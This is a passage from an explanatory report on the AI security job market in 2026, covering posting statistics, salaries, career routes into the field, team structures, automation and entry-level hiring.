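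The consortium also found that postings with senior titles grew by 65% over the year, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. Senior titles make up only 6.7% of cybersecurity postings and junior titles 0.7%. Since postings as a whole grew by 9.5%, postings with neither kind of title must have grown by roughly 6%. These figures cover all of cybersecurity and don't separate out AI security, but they suggest that beginners have few openings.

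The recruitment company CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 cybersecurity postings in the United States alone from January to September, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. But 2025 was unusually busy, and the 2026 figure is only about 4% below the one for 2024. The share of postings that mentioned AI was 14.6%, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, although it reached 20% in September. The two studies cover different countries and mostly different months. Even so, the share doubled in one and fell slightly in the other, so the choice of keywords probably matters a great deal.

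### Pay

The SANS guide lists only pay that employers disclosed, and gives the basis for each range. This is sensible, but it skews the figures towards places such as California and New York, where many employers must publish pay ranges and salaries are high. Most other figures come from companies with a commercial interest. GSDC, for example, sells certificates and says it analysed more than 3,200 postings from July 2024 to December 2025. A single advert, such as xAI's *Security Engineer, GRC Federal Frameworks* (2026), covers only one job but is easier to interpret. GRC (governance, risk and compliance) is the work of setting security rules and showing that an organisation follows them.

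| Job | Pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI security engineer | About $185,000 on average | SANS, in ITPro |
| AI security engineer | $186,000 median | GSDC, for large US cities |
| AI red team specialist | Up to $220,000 | SANS, in ITPro |
| Generative-AI red teamer | $215,000 median | GSDC, for large US cities |
| AI governance, risk and compliance lead | $240,000 | SANS, in ITPro |
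| Mid-level GRC engineer | $100,000–$198,000 | One xAI posting |

The two sellers give roughly similar salary figures for engineers, which makes those figures slightly more credible. The governance figures are further apart, partly because a lead earns more than a mid-level engineer. That gap is also a reason not to treat a headline salary as typical.

Cisco reports that US cybersecurity postings asking for AI skills offer a median salary 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity postings. Those jobs may be more senior or in more expensive cities, so someone who takes a course can't count on a 14.9% raise. Most of the jobs probably involve using AI rather than protecting it.

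### From application security or penetration testing

Application security engineers and penetration testers usually have the least to learn when they move into AI security, at least at companies that build products on other people's models. They already know how to restrict permissions, test a login and explain a flaw to developers. They need to learn why no filter reliably stops prompt injection, how to estimate a failure rate from repeated trials, and how to check a model that grades answers. Testers at companies that train models also need to understand how training can hide flaws in a model.

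Many people can start working in AI security without changing employer. In *I Analyzed 100 AI Cybersecurity Job Postings So You Don't Have To*, Josh (2026) describes reading 100 adverts by hand in April, from companies such as Walmart, Uber and Boeing. Some were for ordinary security engineers but mentioned AI throughout the job description, which shows that large companies outside the AI industry add this work to existing positions. Josh writes for an online community where people practise security skills, and chose adverts that mentioned AI, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such jobs are.

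CyberSN's figures suggest that AI is spreading faster in postings for application security engineers, penetration testers and red teamers, which it counts as one group, than in security postings as a whole. In the first nine months of 2026, 23.3% of the group's postings mentioned AI, up 4.8 percentage points in a year. Some of these employers want people who can use AI to attack ordinary software.

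A candidate with no AI work to show could secure a small email assistant and write a short report on the results. An employer would learn more from that than from a list of jailbreaks.

### From machine learning

Machine-learning engineers already have several of the skills employers ask for. Cisco found that 55% of cybersecurity job postings that mention agents list automation with Python, 34% list experience running models in production, and 29% list experience with the databases that supply documents to a model. These engineers also know how training data shapes a model, which takes security staff much longer to learn.

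Data scientists who move into AI security usually lack practice in thinking about attackers. They need to learn how to write a threat model, how web applications and logins fail, what an intruder does after getting in, and which logs an investigator will want afterwards. They also need to learn to report a flaw so that someone else can reproduce and fix it. Besides detecting poisoned examples, for instance, they need to ask who can write to the training database.

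The obvious employers are companies that train models and public bodies that test them. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical roles in "Next-generation Agentic Controls and Forensics" and a lead role in modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. Judging by the titles, these roles are better suited to someone who understands how models behave than to someone who has only tested websites.

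Machine-learning engineers may find ordinary security departments harder to enter. In the SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026), a survey of 947 people, mostly security leaders, 64% said their organisations use certificates to check skills, and 49% said they test candidates during hiring. Machine-learning engineers seldom hold security certificates, and ISC2's planned AI certificate will require security experience. They may find it easier to take responsibility for security in their current machine-learning team, where often nobody is doing that job.

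### From governance

The governance route can be quite conventional, even at a company that develops its own models. The xAI posting is for someone to take Grok for Government, the company's product for US agencies, through official security approval. The job requires a top-secret clearance and, above all, deep knowledge of NIST's Risk Management Framework and of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A compliance specialist who had never worked on AI could be a strong candidate.

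A compliance specialist still needs some technical knowledge. If a supplier states that its filter blocks 95% of prompt injections, the specialist should ask which attacks the supplier tried, whether anyone adapted those attacks to the filter, and what the AI assistant could do if one got through. They should also ask where a model's training data came from, and accept that the supplier may be unable to answer fully.

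Of the three routes, governance is also the most open to beginners. CyberSN classes 24.1% of US governance, risk and compliance postings as entry-level, compared with 10.4% in offensive security and 9.5% across all the roles it tracks. Governance, risk and compliance jobs make up 14.8% of cybersecurity postings, up 5.4 percentage points since 2023. CyberSN does not separate AI governance from other governance work, so a beginner may spend the first years on audits that don't involve AI.

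### Where the work sits

Companies often put AI specialists in the security department. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ajay Hayre of the recruitment firm Robert Walters, who has seen some businesses create AI-specific jobs within their cybersecurity teams. In 2023, Google said its AI red team worked closely with its conventional red teams, and NVIDIA said its AI red team combined offensive security professionals with data scientists. The US defence department instead makes its data and AI staff responsible for testing AI under attack.

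The AI Security Institute puts its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team under "Risks", with the team for chemical and biological dangers, and its red team under "Solutions", with alignment. Someone who looked for security jobs only in the team with "cyber" in its name could miss those on the red team.

Neither department can secure a finished product like the email assistant alone. The developers choose which tools the assistant has, while security staff are better placed to attack it and to investigate an incident. Cisco recommends that every agent have a named owner before it goes into use, who can explain what it can access, which of its actions are irreversible, and who reviews its mistakes. Naming an owner addresses the common assumption among people who build AI that security is someone else's job, and it matters more than which department employs the specialist.

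Employers also use different words for these jobs. To help with this, ISC2 announced a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on 20 October 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). It aims to bring together security chiefs, human resources managers, large employers, standards bodies and governments. The coalition will produce toolkits rather than a new standard. These will help employers describe jobs, hire for them and organise their staff, and help candidates prepare. Its first meeting was due in November, and Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, hopes to have the first toolkits ready by spring 2027.

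Beale told Poireault that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs in very different ways. This is an informed observation, not a finding from a study of job adverts. Some of the difference is justified, because a bank may mainly need to protect a fraud detector from evasion, while a hospital worries about patient records and diagnoses. A shared vocabulary would help most when two employers want the same work done but describe it so differently that a candidate finds only one of the adverts. ISC2 has an interest in this, since Beale expects its new certificate to help define the jobs.

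### Will AI take over the work?

AI systems already find and fix flaws in ordinary software. Seven teams reached the final of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, with systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source code. All seven systems are now public. Cisco notes that Google uses agents such as CodeMender for the same purpose, and that Anthropic rates its Claude Mythos Preview above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding flaws. Employers with tools like these need fewer people to search code for familiar mistakes.

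Cisco expects the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to sorting them. If a tool reports 300 possible flaws overnight and an engineer can check ten a day, checking them all will take six weeks, and another list may arrive the next morning. But AI can also help sort the list and write the patches, so people may not do this work for long.

US hiring fits this account loosely. According to CyberSN, postings for penetration testers fell 26.6% and those for red teamers fell 12.4% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Postings for application security engineers rose 9.9%, and those for security architects rose 14%. A single quarter is weak evidence, since budgets and the time of year also affect hiring, but these numbers are worth watching for anyone planning a career purely in testing.

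Protecting AI is harder to automate in one respect. An automatic patcher works best when a flaw has a known kind of fix and a test can confirm that the fix worked, and prompt injection has neither. Securing the email assistant means deciding which tools it may use and how often employees will put up with approving its messages, and someone at the company has to answer for that decision. Testing is easier to automate, because much of it consists of sending hundreds of variations on an attack and grading the answers. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people still outperformed automated attacks on language models, but models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor basis for choosing a career.

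Companies are adopting AI faster than they secure it, which creates plenty of security work. Cisco cites a 2025 IBM report in which 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked basic access controls for AI. This is a reason to expect demand for security staff, but much of it will be for people who understand access control, and most large companies already employ some.

Even so, the job titles could last. Cloud security engineers still account for 9% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 about two decades after Amazon began renting out servers, and application security engineers account for 7%. No AI security job is among the eight most common roles. At ordinary companies, the work may become part of these older jobs, as it already has in half of the jobs on SANS's list. Specialists have better prospects at companies that train models, where the work requires knowledge that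 other security staff lack, though those companies are also the best equipped to automate it.

### Getting a first job

Coker reports that 56% of security professionals in a July 2026 ISC2 survey said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year. SANS found that among organisations whose teams had changed because of AI, 32% had cut SOC and other security analyst roles, more than had cut any other kind of role. Only 4% of the organisations it surveyed had trouble filling entry-level jobs.

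Sorting alerts and writing up incidents is dull, but it taught many people what normal systems look like and how attackers behave. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity at the National Football League, told Coker that people can't skip that stage. An AI security specialist needs the same background to judge whether an assistant's odd behaviour is an attack or an ordinary fault.

Employers' expectations of new recruits make the problem worse. In a Cisco survey of 8,000 security leaders, 53% expected securing complex, autonomous AI systems to be the top skill for entry-level staff by 2030, but there are few junior jobs in which to learn it. Cisco suggests rotations in which junior staff do basic tasks by hand and check the work of AI systems. Employers would have to pay for that time, and only 25% of the leaders surveyed put people among their top three areas for investment over the next two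 years, compared with 36% for AI-powered defence.
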